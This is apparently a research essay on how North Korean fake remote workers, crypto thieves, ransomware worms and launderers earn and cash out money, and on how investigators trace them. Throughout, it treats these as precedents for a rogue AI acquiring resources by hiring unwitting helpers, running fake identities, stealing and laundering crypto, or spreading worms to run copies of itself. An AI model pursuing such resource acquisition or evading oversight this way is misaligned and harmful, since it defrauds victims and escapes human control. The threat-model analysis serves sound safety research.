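Christina Chapman of Arizona ran the best-known laptop farm from October 2020 to October 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*, the workers she helped used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American businesses and two international companies. Gerut (2025) puts their pay at $17.1 million.

Chapman's tasks were mostly simple, but someone in the United States had to do them. She received the laptops, kept more than 90 of them running in her home, and noted which employer and false identity went with each. She shipped another 49 devices abroad, including some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Schneier (2025), in *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies*, adds that she processed the workers' pay through her own bank accounts. She charged $176,850 for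 this work, according to Fortune (2025), or about 1% of the wages. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Other cases show similar arrangements on a smaller scale. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) describes how Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who hosted laptops, including Zhenxing Wang. The two men set up shell companies to receive the wages. Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track to prison* (2026) covers the separate cases of Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports the charges against Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena.

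| Helpers | Companies | Wages | Wages per company | Helpers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 311 | $17.1 million | $55,000 | $176,850 (1%) |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and others | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About $50,000 | Nearly $700,000 (14%) |
| Prince and Knoot | Nearly 70 | Over $1.2 million | About $17,000 | $89,000 to Prince (9% of his workers' wages) |
| Bostelle and Pena (alleged) | About 70 | Over $3 million | About $43,000 | — |

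Many of these jobs were probably short. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* describes them as six-figure positions, so $55,000 would be at most about six months' pay. The workers must have spent much of their time looking for new employers.

Helpers cost little, but American police can arrest them. By May 2026, prosecutors had convicted eight people in five months for running laptop farms. That September, federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Researchers still expected the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

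Replacement helpers are not hard to find. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found brokers in Ukraine selling packages of identity documents, online accounts and access to a local computer for an average of $120 to $160. Some people advertise laptop hosting on social media as "passive income" and describe the clients as Chinese. A helper may therefore not know who the client is. Chapman claimed that she had helped North Korea unwittingly, although she pleaded guilty. An AI could likewise hire people without revealing that it was an AI.

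Some freelance jobs need no company laptop, and some clients pay in cryptocurrency, so Chapman's case may overstate how much physical help these jobs need. But workers inside North Korea depend more on foreign helpers to find jobs and move money than workers abroad do, though they can earn about as much. Their situation is also the closest to that of an AI with only an internet connection.

### How employers find out

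Employers can discover a false worker by checking documents, noticing a request to send wages to an account in a different name, or finding unexpected remote-control software on a company laptop. These signs are easier to notice if the worker does something harmful, because someone who simply writes the code they were hired to write gives an employer less reason to investigate. The security company KnowBe4 unknowingly hired a fake worker who began loading malware as soon as the company's computer arrived, according to ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms*.

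Payment companies have also closed some of the workers' accounts, which delayed or blocked their wages. The workers have responded by using more cryptocurrency and borrowing more accounts from helpers.

By 2025, the workers were using AI to create profile pictures and write applications. ITPro reported in May 2026 that the workers increasingly used voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews and a face-swapping app to put their own faces on stolen identity documents. These tools make it easier to get hired, but they can't receive a laptop in the post or open a bank account in person. It's unclear whether the tools have raised the scheme's income, because the latest overall estimate is for 2024.

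AI could also help one person do several jobs at once. North Korean workers often did this already, and in late 2024 one used at least 12 identities to look for work in Europe and the United States. An AI could run many more identities, but each would still have to pass the employer's checks, and a company that discovered one could warn other companies.

Employers can face further losses after they discover a fake employee. Since October 2024, more workers have threatened to publish a company's data or source code after losing their jobs. Investigation and repairs can also cost more than the wages. The companies in Knoot's case paid his workers more than $250,000, then spent over $500,000 checking and fixing their systems.

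### A few very large thefts

North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts bring in more than its fake employees do. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributes to North Korea 31 thefts worth $1.19 billion in 2024, and nine worth $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. According to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026), the US State Department later said that the country had stolen another $400 million, which took the 2025 total above $2 billion.

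In February 2025, hackers stole $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Bybit kept the money in a digital wallet that required several employees to approve each transfer. The hackers attacked the company that supplied the wallet software, probably by posing as recruiters and sending one of its developers a job test that contained malware. They then altered what Bybit's employees saw on their screens, so that the employees gave them control of the wallet while thinking they were approving a routine transfer. The hackers had reportedly turned all of the money into ordinary currency by September.

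This one theft accounted for about 70% of the 2025 total. Without it, North Korea would have stolen about $600 million that year, half as much as in 2024. Three thefts of $235 million to $308 million each made up 70% of the 2024 total. The median theft that year was $5 million. One hacking group, TraderTraitor, took about $2.58 billion of the $2.84 billion stolen over the whole period.

UN monitors investigated 97 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies from 2017 to 2024, worth about $3.6 billion, according to Digital Watch's *North Korea’s alleged $147.5 million crypto laundering revealed by UN*. DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* puts North Korea's theft from the Ronin Network during that period at $615 million, equal to about a sixth of that sum.

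A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to what a thief can expect. An AI that copied these methods might get very little for months and then steal more in one day than the ransomware group Conti received in a year. It could not count on repeating the theft, since few companies hold $1 billion that hackers can move, and those that do have studied the Bybit attack. But one theft would be enough for an AI that didn't need money again.

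Wages are a steadier source of income than theft. The IT workers also stole from their employers, but the monitors attribute only nine of the 2024 thefts to them, worth $23 million in total. The workers earned at least 15 times as much in wages.

### What the state supplied

North Korea is the strongest evidence that a group can earn billions through remote work and hacking, even when most governments are trying to stop it. Its income is better documented than that of most criminals, partly because victims usually announce large cryptocurrency thefts. Estimates of its remote workers' wages are less reliable because they rely heavily on unpublished information from governments that oppose North Korea.

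But the workers and hackers did not start from nothing. North Korea selects talented graduates for its hacking units, and its intelligence agency created a special team to steal cryptocurrency in 2016 or 2017. Before they go home, IT workers abroad train newcomers in programming and English. Managers find them documents and payment accounts, and some teams have minders who discourage defections. China and Russia host most of the workers abroad, while the hackers work for a government that has no interest in arresting them.

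State support also lets the hackers spend a long time on attempts that mostly fail. In 2024, one group contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in over a dozen countries. Three of the companies it successfully attacked lost about $25 million between them. A private gang could do this too, but it would have to pay its members until an attack succeeded.

North Korea can also use the proceeds. It wants foreign currency for its weapons programmes and already has officials who buy equipment in secret. In 2025, one of them planned to use cryptocurrency to buy an armoured vehicle worth nearly $1 million.

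Stolen money is much less useful without an organisation that can move it and cash it out. In March 2024, a North Korean developer who had got a job with the online game Munchables took $62.5 million from it. He and his associates were poorly prepared to move the money and cashed out only $6,220. They returned the rest the next day, after talks with the creator of the network the game ran on.

An AI would need some of this support less than North Korea's workers do. It might already have the skills they spend years learning, and it could persist through many failed attempts if it had enough computing power. It would still lack a government's protection and a network of loyal officials abroad. Remote work is a better precedent than crypto theft for an AI that starts with nothing, because a single job needs little more than ordinary programming skills, a false identity and sometimes a helper.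 But the AI would need about 14,600 jobs paying $100,000 each to earn in a year what the Bybit thieves took.

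## Why did WannaCry and NotPetya earn almost nothing?

WannaCry, ransomware that hit hospitals, railway stations and companies around the world in May 2017, collected only about $140,000. Security experts and governments generally blame North Korea for it. The following month, malware called NotPetya caused roughly $10 billion in damage and collected about $10,000. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

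### How the two attacks spread

WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, malware that copies itself from one computer to another on its own. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed for spying. EternalBlue attacked an old file-sharing feature of Windows and gave the attacker full control of the computer without the user having to open a file or click on a link.

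*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, describes how WannaCry spread. About 400 million computers were vulnerable until Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published a stolen exploit for the flaw on 14 April, and WannaCry appeared on 12 May, when many people still hadn't installed the fix. The worm searched local networks and the internet for vulnerable machines and infected about 230,000.

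NotPetya began on 27 June in accounting software used by 80% of Ukrainian firms. It spread only within networks it had already entered, but it could infect even computers that had Microsoft's fix by using passwords it found in the memory of other machines. It infected about 670,000 computers. Some belonged to foreign companies, such as the shipping firm Maersk, whose Ukrainian computers were linked to the rest of their networks.

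### What the wallets received

Both groups of attackers demanded bitcoin, so the public ledger shows what they received. By 3 August 2017, the three WannaCry addresses had received 338 payments totalling 52.2 bitcoins, then worth $142,362, according to The Register's *WannaCrypt victims paid out over $140k in Bitcoin to get files unscrambled* (2017).

Conti, Gangwal and Ruj (2018), in *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns*, checked the same addresses in December and found 341 payments totalling 53.3 bitcoins. They valued each payment at the average exchange rate on the day it was made, for a total of $99,549. The two counts agree closely, and most of the difference in their dollar totals comes from the rise in bitcoin's price after the victims had paid. Halstead and Righetti give $250,000, which would match the same coins valued at about $4,700 each, a price bitcoin reached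 later that year.

Not all of these payments were ransoms. Conti and colleagues found 238 that matched the amounts demanded, worth $86,077. For NotPetya they found 70 payments worth $10,284, but only 33 matched the $300 ransom, and the other 37 averaged about $12. The security company Recorded Future counted almost the same total at the time, $10,263, but attributed it to 45 victims.

The table compares the worms with a targeted attack on the meat company JBS in 2021. The JBS ransom appears in *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022), which analyses 13,497 ransom payments.

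| | WannaCry | NotPetya | JBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | About 230,000 computers | About 670,000 computers | One company |
| Payments | 341 | 70 | 1 |
| Income at the time of payment | $99,549 | $10,284 | About $11 million |
| Income per infected computer | 43 cents | 1.5 cents | — |
| Estimated economic damage | About $1 billion | About $10 billion | — |

JBS alone paid about 100 times as much ransom as the victims of both worms combined. WannaCry earned 43 cents per infected computer, so it would have had to infect more than 25 million to match JBS's payment. Even renting out an infected device for a year probably earns more than 43 cents.

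WannaCry infected a huge number of computers but seems to have earned only about as much as an ordinary "commodity" ransomware operation, so its income per computer was unusually low. Oosthoek and colleagues define commodity ransomware as ransomware that attacks indiscriminately and demands a fixed price, and they separate it from ransomware as a service. The 71 commodity operations in their data received $5.5 million in total, an average of about $77,000 each, while 16 ransomware-as-a-service operations received $95.7 million. The data is incomplete because it relies partly on reports from the public.

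### Why so few victims paid

A ransomware group has to know who has paid before it can unlock the right computer. WannaCry's programmers meant to identify payers by giving each victim a separate bitcoin address. Because of a bug in their code, the ransom note instead showed one of three shared addresses, so the attackers couldn't reliably tell who had paid.

Dark Reading's *WannaCry Ransom Bitcoins Withdrawn from Online Wallets* (2017) reports that experts warned victims that paying would not guarantee the return of their files. The price was low enough that some paid anyway. The attackers demanded $300, rising to $600 after three days, and threatened to delete the files after seven. Payments peaked on 15 May, three days after the outbreak, when the addresses received about $24,000. Conti and colleagues identified only 46 ransom payments for the higher amount.

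Criminals can sometimes collect ransoms even when all their victims pay to the same address. Oosthoek and colleagues found that one commodity ransomware operation had received 697 payments at a single address. Such groups presumably identified payers some other way, such as by exchanging emails with them. That may be manageable for a few hundred victims, but WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a few days.

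WannaCry also stopped encrypting new computers after about seven hours. Before encrypting any files, the worm tried to contact a particular web domain, and it shut down if it got a response. Its programmers may have added this check to make the worm harder for security researchers to study. The researcher Marcus Hutchins found the domain in the code and registered it, so new copies got a response and shut down.

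This "kill switch" greatly reduced the number of victims, but it doesn't explain why there was only one payment for about every 670 infected computers. The payment rate among computers whose files were locked may have been somewhat higher, because the 230,000 may include computers that WannaCry infected after the kill switch had stopped it from locking files, when it was still spreading slowly.

NotPetya's payment system was even weaker. Victims had to send $300 to a single bitcoin address, then email proof of payment and a long identification code to one account at Posteo, a German email provider. Posteo blocked the account within hours, which left victims no way to ask for a key. According to Quartz, payments stopped less than a day after the attack began.

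Deleting the account probably kept victims from paying for files they could not have recovered, because NotPetya's operators had no way to reverse the damage. For that reason, most researchers think the ransom note was meant to make sabotage look like ordinary crime. A week later, someone with access to the bitcoin address offered to sell a master key for 100 bitcoins, about $260,000, and made two small payments from the address, apparently to prove the offer was genuine. Quartz wrote that the offer came far too late for anyone to accept.

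### Spreading and collecting are separate problems

A worm's operators can reach a new computer without the owner's cooperation, but they collect a ransom only if the owner decides to pay. They also need a way to recognise the payment, communicate with the victim and restore the files. Any of these steps can fail even if the worm spreads perfectly. NotPetya's operators lost their only means of communicating with victims when an email provider enforced its rules.

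The ransom was also the same for every victim. A $300 demand might suit someone who has lost family photographs, but it is tiny for a company whose factories have stopped. WannaCry charged per computer, so a company with 1,000 infected machines would have owed $300,000 to recover them all. But it would have had to make 1,000 payments to a group that couldn't tell who had sent them. Groups that run targeted attacks set one price for the whole network, and may first read a victim's financial records to see what it can afford.

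Spreading quickly also attracts attention. WannaCry's earnings sat untouched for 12 weeks while Quartz ran a public bot that reported every movement of the coins. The criminals behind Conficker, an earlier worm, built a large botnet but never used it for a major attack because scrutiny had made it "too hot to use". In 2017, the anonymous developer of EternalRocks, another worm based on the leaked exploits, shut it down within weeks of press coverage.

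Halstead and Righetti think these risks help explain why criminal groups haven't released worms designed to damage as many computers as possible. A worm could infect machines in the country that shelters its operators and give the authorities there a reason to arrest them. Negotiating with thousands of small victims also takes more work than negotiating with a few rich ones. An AI could handle the negotiations more cheaply, but it would still attract the authorities' attention.

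North Korea has not released another worm on this scale. It had already stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, about 800 times what WannaCry's victims paid, and has since earned far more from targeted thefts.

### What a better worm might have earned

Neither attack shows how much a well-built worm could earn for operators who wanted money. NotPetya's operators were trying to damage Ukraine. WannaCry's motive is less clear. Quartz reported that the attack was generally seen as more political than financial, while Halstead and Righetti conclude that North Korea apparently wanted the money. They also mention Hutchins's theory that the worm escaped before it was finished, which would explain some of its mistakes.

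Locky, a ransomware family spread by email, is a better example of mass extortion with a working payment system. It gave each victim a new bitcoin address and received at least $7.8 million, according to *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018), nearly 80 times as much as WannaCry. But Locky was exceptional. The second most profitable family in the same analysis received at least $1.9 million, and the fifteenth only about $8,000.

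We can roughly estimate how much WannaCry could have earned with better programming. If 1% of the 230,000 infected computers had led to a $300 payment, the attackers would have received $690,000. If every one had, they would have received $69 million, still less than the $75 million Dark Angels got from one company. Without the kill switch, though, the worm might have reached many more machines. Ten million infections at a 1% payment rate would have brought in $30 million.

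That would be plenty for an AI starting with nothing, but the example assumes that the payment rate wouldn't fall while the whole world was discussing the attack. Many people wait until the deadline to pay, which would give victims, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges time to react.

Extortion is also only one use for a worm. An AI that wanted processing power, passwords or somewhere to run copies of itself could take them without asking the owners for anything. WannaCry's broken payment system has little bearing on those aims, but the attention it attracted is relevant because an owner who discovers an infection can remove it.

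### Are exploits the bottleneck?

Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of building a worm like WannaCry is obtaining an "elite exploit". Such an exploit has to work against more than ten million computers, give the attacker a high level of control, and infect a machine over a network without its user doing anything. EternalBlue met all of these conditions.

Their main evidence is that WannaCry and NotPetya, the only worms after 2008 in a dataset of major worms from 1998 to 2023, both appeared within three months of the leak. Prices support the same conclusion. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while software that encrypts or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000. The NSA's analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue.

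But the leak didn't make the rest easy. Anyone could download EternalBlue from mid-April, yet the two highly destructive worms that followed both came from groups that experts link to states. The mistakes in WannaCry suggest that even a state's hackers can struggle with the remaining work. Russia or North Korea may also have already had similar exploits but preferred to save them for spying. Once EternalBlue was public and Microsoft had fixed the flaw, they had less to lose by using it.

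Elite exploits may not be necessary either. A worm might combine several weaker exploits, or use AI to adapt to each computer it encounters. Scientific American describes a prototype AI-driven worm that doesn't depend on a single weakness, though its creators have run it only in an isolated virtual environment.

Halstead and Righetti estimated how much AI could increase the danger by multiplying the probability of a major worm attack by the damage it would cause. For instance, a 20% annual chance of a $10 billion attack gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. They put the damage from WannaCry at about $1 billion and think the worst versions of either WannaCry or NotPetya could have cost around $100 billion.

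They also asked cybersecurity experts and people with a strong record in forecasting competitions to consider a world in which freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

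These numbers are fragile. Only 21 people took part in the first round, in mid-2025, and 17 in the second, only four of them experts. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of these experts had commented on drafts of the study.

AI has also advanced faster than the respondents predicted. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They don't think their threshold has been met, since Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that such a version would meet it.

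The study estimates how much worms would cost their victims, not how much the worms' operators would earn. Better exploits would help a worm spread without making its victims any more willing to pay. The participants disagreed widely about whether well-organised groups, such as criminal gangs and terrorists, would want to use a worm. Halstead and Righetti gave a 4% chance that at least one such group would launch a destructive worm within a year if it could. The median expert said 60%, and the median forecaster said 90%.

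## What stops criminals from spending what they steal?

Thieves often can't spend stolen money right away, because they depend on other people to cash it out. A bank has to accept the deposit, an exchange has to buy the coins, or a launderer has to do both for a fee, and any of them can refuse, report the customer or keep the money. In the early 2010s, this dependence stopped some criminal businesses from operating. By 2025, well-organised thieves could usually pay to get around it.

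### Who can block the money

Banks check their customers' identities and can sometimes recall a transfer if the victim reports it quickly, which is how the FBI freezes some of the proceeds of fraud. A customer can dispute a card payment even months later, and if the shop has vanished, the shop's bank bears the loss.

Banks charge risky businesses more to process payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that a processor might take 10% or more of such a business's revenue, compared with less than 2% for some ordinary shops. The processor would commonly hold back another 10% for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes. A business with sales of $1 million a month could have $600,000 tied up, and could lose all of it if it were accused of a crime.

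Cryptocurrency removes some of these obstacles. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment, and bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it. But companies issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. The largest issuers can freeze the coins at any address, so the holder can't spend them. A thief can avoid that risk by holding bitcoin, but the ledger still shows where the coins came from, and an exchange can freeze them once somebody deposits them there.

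### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and followed them to online shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to just 45 sales programs and brands. Spammers earned a commission for bringing in customers, while the organisations behind the shops arranged payment and delivery.

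To find out where the money went, the researchers placed orders themselves. They paid with prepaid Visa cards from a company that let them see the transaction records, which identified the seller's bank. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 went through. Nearly half of the failures involved a single organisation, which may have grown suspicious of so many orders.

The 76 transactions led to 13 banks. Weighted by spam volume, three of them handled payment for over 95% of the goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan accounted for more than 60%. The banks' shares of actual sales could have been different. The researchers assumed that each organisation used the same bank for all its shops, and their repeat orders almost always supported this.

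Other parts of the business were concentrated too, but sellers could replace them cheaply. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Opening a new account for taking card payments required days or weeks of checks by a bank willing to accept a risky customer. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks, but the researchers saw only one new bank.

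### What happened when the card networks acted

In June 2011, Visa raised its fines for banks that served sellers of counterfeit goods and tightened its rules for online pharmacies. Brand owners began making test purchases themselves, and the card networks used the results to find the seller's bank and demand that it act. Krebs on Security (2012) argued that this approach might work far better than the tougher anti-piracy laws American politicians had proposed.

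McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations for two years and had data on which of their accounts brand owners had complained about. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy something from the same organisation:

| Next purchase after an account disappeared | Accounts with no complaint | Accounts with a complaint |
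|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but hardly changed the share that stopped selling altogether. Switching banks was still expensive, because a seller would probably forfeit the money its old bank had held back, which in many cases could exceed $1 million.

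The results also differed between trades. Complaints were made about 16 accounts used by software sellers and 32 used by pharmacies. No later purchase succeeded through six of the software accounts and four of the pharmacy accounts. One large software company had pursued every seller of pirated programs and each new account they opened, so a bank that accepted them could expect immediate trouble. Several sellers closed, and two kept their banks by dropping that company's products, which left it with no grounds for complaint.

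The pharmacies were richer and faced a less thorough campaign. Some tried to keep out test buyers by demanding identity documents, which also drove away real customers. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were going through, and another complained on a forum that "Visa is burning us with napalm." Other pharmacies disguised what they were selling, at the risk of large penalties.

By 2016, this pressure had also led intermediaries to sell card processing designed to withstand such complaints. McCoy (2016), in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, called these services essential to the profits of counterfeit shops. Sellers had also tried bitcoin, but it failed, probably because their customers could easily buy elsewhere with a card. Ransomware groups had less trouble getting paid in bitcoin, since a company that can't open its files has a strong reason to learn how to buy it.

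### The Bitfinex hoard

A criminal who has stolen a large sum in cryptocurrency still needs somebody to buy it. In August 2016, a hacker took about 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. In February 2022, after tracing the coins to a couple in New York, the US Department of Justice seized all it could find, about 94,000. Almost four fifths of the stolen bitcoin had gone unspent for five and a half years.

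The other 25,000 or so coins had left the thief's wallet gradually, at an average of about 12 a day. Selling everything at once would have meant offering some of the most closely watched coins in the world to exchanges that could freeze them. Smaller sales attracted less attention, but each one gave investigators another transaction to follow.

The unspent share overstates how hard the coins were to sell, because there was also a good reason to keep them. Bitcoin's price rose more than sixtyfold over the period, so the coins the government recovered were worth about $3.6 billion. The increase also made the theft a more valuable target for investigators, a risk shared by the bitcoin that prosecutors tied to the Prince Group's chairman.

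### A year of laundering the Bybit money

The North Korean hackers who stole $1.46 billion from Bybit in February 2025 moved much faster, even though researchers had identified the first addresses within 18 minutes, according to the security company Hacken. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, then published running totals, which ForkLog (2025) reported. The last row of the table converts dollar amounts from *Bybit hack update* (Poddar, 2025) into shares of $1.4 billion.

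| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Lost to investigators | Frozen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% | ForkLog |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% | ForkLog |
| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% | ForkLog |
| Late May | About 50% | 46% ($644 million) | 4.5% ($63 million) | Poddar |

In the first half of March, investigators picked up the trail of about $170 million they had lost track of, so coins that "go dark" can sometimes be traced again. The hackers then relied more on services that mix many people's coins together, and within about two months investigators had lost track of nearly half of the money.

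Investigators could trace most of the coins stolen from Bybit but could freeze very few. A tracing company can see which address holds stolen bitcoin, but it can't freeze the coins unless they reach a business that controls them and is willing to help. By 4 March, the hackers had converted 83% of the stolen cryptocurrency into bitcoin. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests that they prefer bitcoin because it is harder to trace.

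Exchanges also varied greatly in how much they helped. In one case that Hacken describes, about $150,000 was seized because it reached an exchange. Another exchange, which did not check its customers' identities, handled about $200 million of the stolen money before shutting down.

The tracing company Elliptic estimated that the hackers had laundered more than $1 billion within six months, mostly through traders, thought to be Chinese, who deal privately instead of on a public exchange. After a year, they had processed the "overwhelming majority" of the money, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026). The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* puts the share at over 80% in under six months, but this includes money that had reached launderers and decentralised trading platforms, whether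 or not North Korea could spend it. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reported a complete cash-out by September, but that can't include the coins that others had frozen.

How much North Korea finally received is unknown, but the Wilson Center expected it to be "far below" $1.5 billion. Even so, the theft's size and fame seem to have delayed the hackers by months, whereas the poorly prepared Munchables thief had to return almost everything.

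Later thieves have also started laundering money quickly. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) describes an April theft from Kelp DAO, a blockchain-based financial service. The hackers had moved about $175 million into two new wallets and begun to disguise its origin while parts of the industry were still trying to block them.

### Laundering for hire

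The Bybit hackers could move so much partly because laundering had become a large service industry. In an analysis republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis estimated that Chinese-language laundering networks received $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That was about a fifth of the laundering it identified worldwide, which had grown from $10 billion in 2020 to $82 billion. Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that the networks had grown from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 in a few years.

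Estimates of the total differ sixfold. A US Senate Banking Committee document cites both the Chainalysis figure and an estimate of over $100 billion from TRM, another tracing company. Chainalysis calls its figure a lower bound because it includes only services the company has identified, but money that passes through two services may count twice. The networks certainly handle billions of dollars a year, but the gap between the estimates makes any precise market share doubtful.

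The networks handle $16.1 billion a year, or about $44 million a day. If the Bybit hackers laundered $1 billion over six months, they moved about $5.5 million a day, an eighth of that volume. This record theft was therefore large but manageable for the industry as a whole.

Some of this capacity comes from people who have stolen nothing. China limits how much money its residents can take abroad, and wealthy people who want to evade the limits need foreign funds. Criminals have money abroad that they want to exchange. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, told Chainalysis that launderers profit by matching the two groups. The launderers' supply of buyers therefore depends partly on China's limits, which police in other countries can't change.

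The networks also partly protect customers from the kind of cheating that BlackCat's affiliate complained about. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026) explains that they advertise on "guarantee" platforms, which hold a customer's payment until the launderer has done the work. Customers also leave ratings. When the messaging service Telegram removed some accounts belonging to Huione, one of the largest platforms, launderers continued to advertise on other platforms.

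Services that openly sell stolen cryptocurrency provide the clearest evidence on fees. Buyers sometimes pay 10% to 20% below the normal price, which compensates them for the risk of seizure or prosecution. In late 2025, these services took an average of 1.6 minutes to clear transfers of more than $10,000. That average covers only the time one automated service holds the money, not the whole process of turning a large theft into spendable cash. Networks that rely on money mules are slower and less predictable, because somebody has to move each payment through a personal account.

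Some criminals have steadily reduced their use of ordinary exchanges, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds. The Chinese-language networks now launder more than 10% of the money stolen in cryptocurrency investment fraud. It is hard to tell how well the exchanges' own checks work. Binance, a large exchange, cited Chainalysis data when it announced a sharp fall in illicit funds on its platform, but Chainalysis said the figures left out key crime data, according to ICIJ, an organisation of investigative journalists.

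### How much a thief can expect to keep

The Bybit figures and the launderers' prices suggest that a large, organised thief keeps roughly 75% to 85% of the stolen money, with most of it available after six to 12 months. This estimate assumes that others freeze 4.5% of the money and that buyers take a discount of 10% to 20% on the rest.

The estimate could be too high. It combines freezes from one theft with advertised discounts that the Bybit hackers may not have received, and it assumes they paid only one fee. If they paid a 20% fee twice, their share would fall to about 61%. The estimate also leaves out later seizures, such as that of most of the Bitfinex coins more than five years after they were stolen.

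The amount that smaller or less prepared thieves end up with varies much more, and was almost nothing in the Munchables theft. They may not know which launderers to trust, and one dishonest launderer can take everything. An organisation that steals repeatedly can test launderers with small sums and offer them more business if they deal honestly.

The need to launder stolen cryptocurrency therefore no longer does much to stop large organised actors from using it, even in amounts above $1 billion. Launderers still take a share of the money, and the process delays its use. An AI with no criminal contacts could look for launderers by message, as human customers do, and guarantee platforms would reduce its need for an established reputation. It would still have to trust strangers with the money, and a six-month wait matters more to an AI that has to pay for its servers every month than to a government.

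## How are anonymous operators identified?

A thief who has found a willing launderer can still lose everything if investigators identify him. In four of the six main cases below, the best-known clue to the operator's identity came from his life outside the crime, such as a personal email address in an old forum post or an admission to a colleague. Identification took from six months to more than five years.

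### Following coins to a name

Bitcoin's ledger lists addresses instead of people, so an investigator has to work out which addresses belong together and who owns them. Suppose a woman has 3 bitcoin at one address and 2 at another, and wants to pay a shop 4. Her wallet software spends both amounts in one transaction, sends 4 to the shop and returns 1 to her at a new "change address". Anyone reading the ledger can infer that the first two addresses probably have the same owner, because the transaction needed the secret keys to both. If she later spends from one of them together with a third address, the investigator can add the third to the group.

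Researchers were already grouping addresses this way when Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). The team made 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet providers, gambling sites and shops to learn which addresses those businesses used. This labelled only 1,070 addresses, but each label applied to every address in its group, and the team extended the groups by adding change addresses. They could then name more than 1.8 million of about 12 million addresses.

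The last step requires legal powers that researchers don't have. When stolen coins reach an exchange, police can order it to reveal whose account received them. Meiklejohn and colleagues followed the coins from seven thefts and, in six cases, saw some reach known exchanges. In one of the thefts, a thief took 3,171 bitcoin from the gambling site Betcoin in April 2012, waited 11 months, then split off small amounts in a long chain of payments. The researchers saw only about 374 of these coins arrive at exchanges, but a single deposit can be enough for police to get a name.

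### How far can investigators trust the groups?

It is often hard to tell which address in a transaction received the change. By the researchers' own check, their first rule for identifying change addresses mislabelled 13% of those it picked out. They reduced this to 0.17% by allowing for a betting site that paid winnings back to the same address, and by waiting a week before labelling anything. Even then, the rule grouped 1.6 million addresses under one supposed owner, combining the exchange Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and other businesses, because a single false link joins two whole groups. The researchers had to exclude more transactions and remove some links by hand. Their check also caught only mistakes that later activity exposed, so the true error rate was probably higher.

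*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested such rules on transactions where the change address was already known. A rule based on round payment amounts found up to 47% of the change addresses and wrongly picked 1.2% of the other addresses. A rule based on the number of outputs found 28% and wrongly picked 13%. If each transaction has one change address and one payment address, nearly a third of the second rule's labels would be wrong. Investigators who use only the best rules can avoid most false links, but they will miss many true ones.

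A safer method is to assume that addresses spent from in the same transaction belong to one owner. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) reports that this rule alone can identify more than 69% of the addresses in one type of wallet. It works mainly because people reuse addresses and combine their coins unnecessarily. It fails when several people deliberately combine their payments in one transaction.

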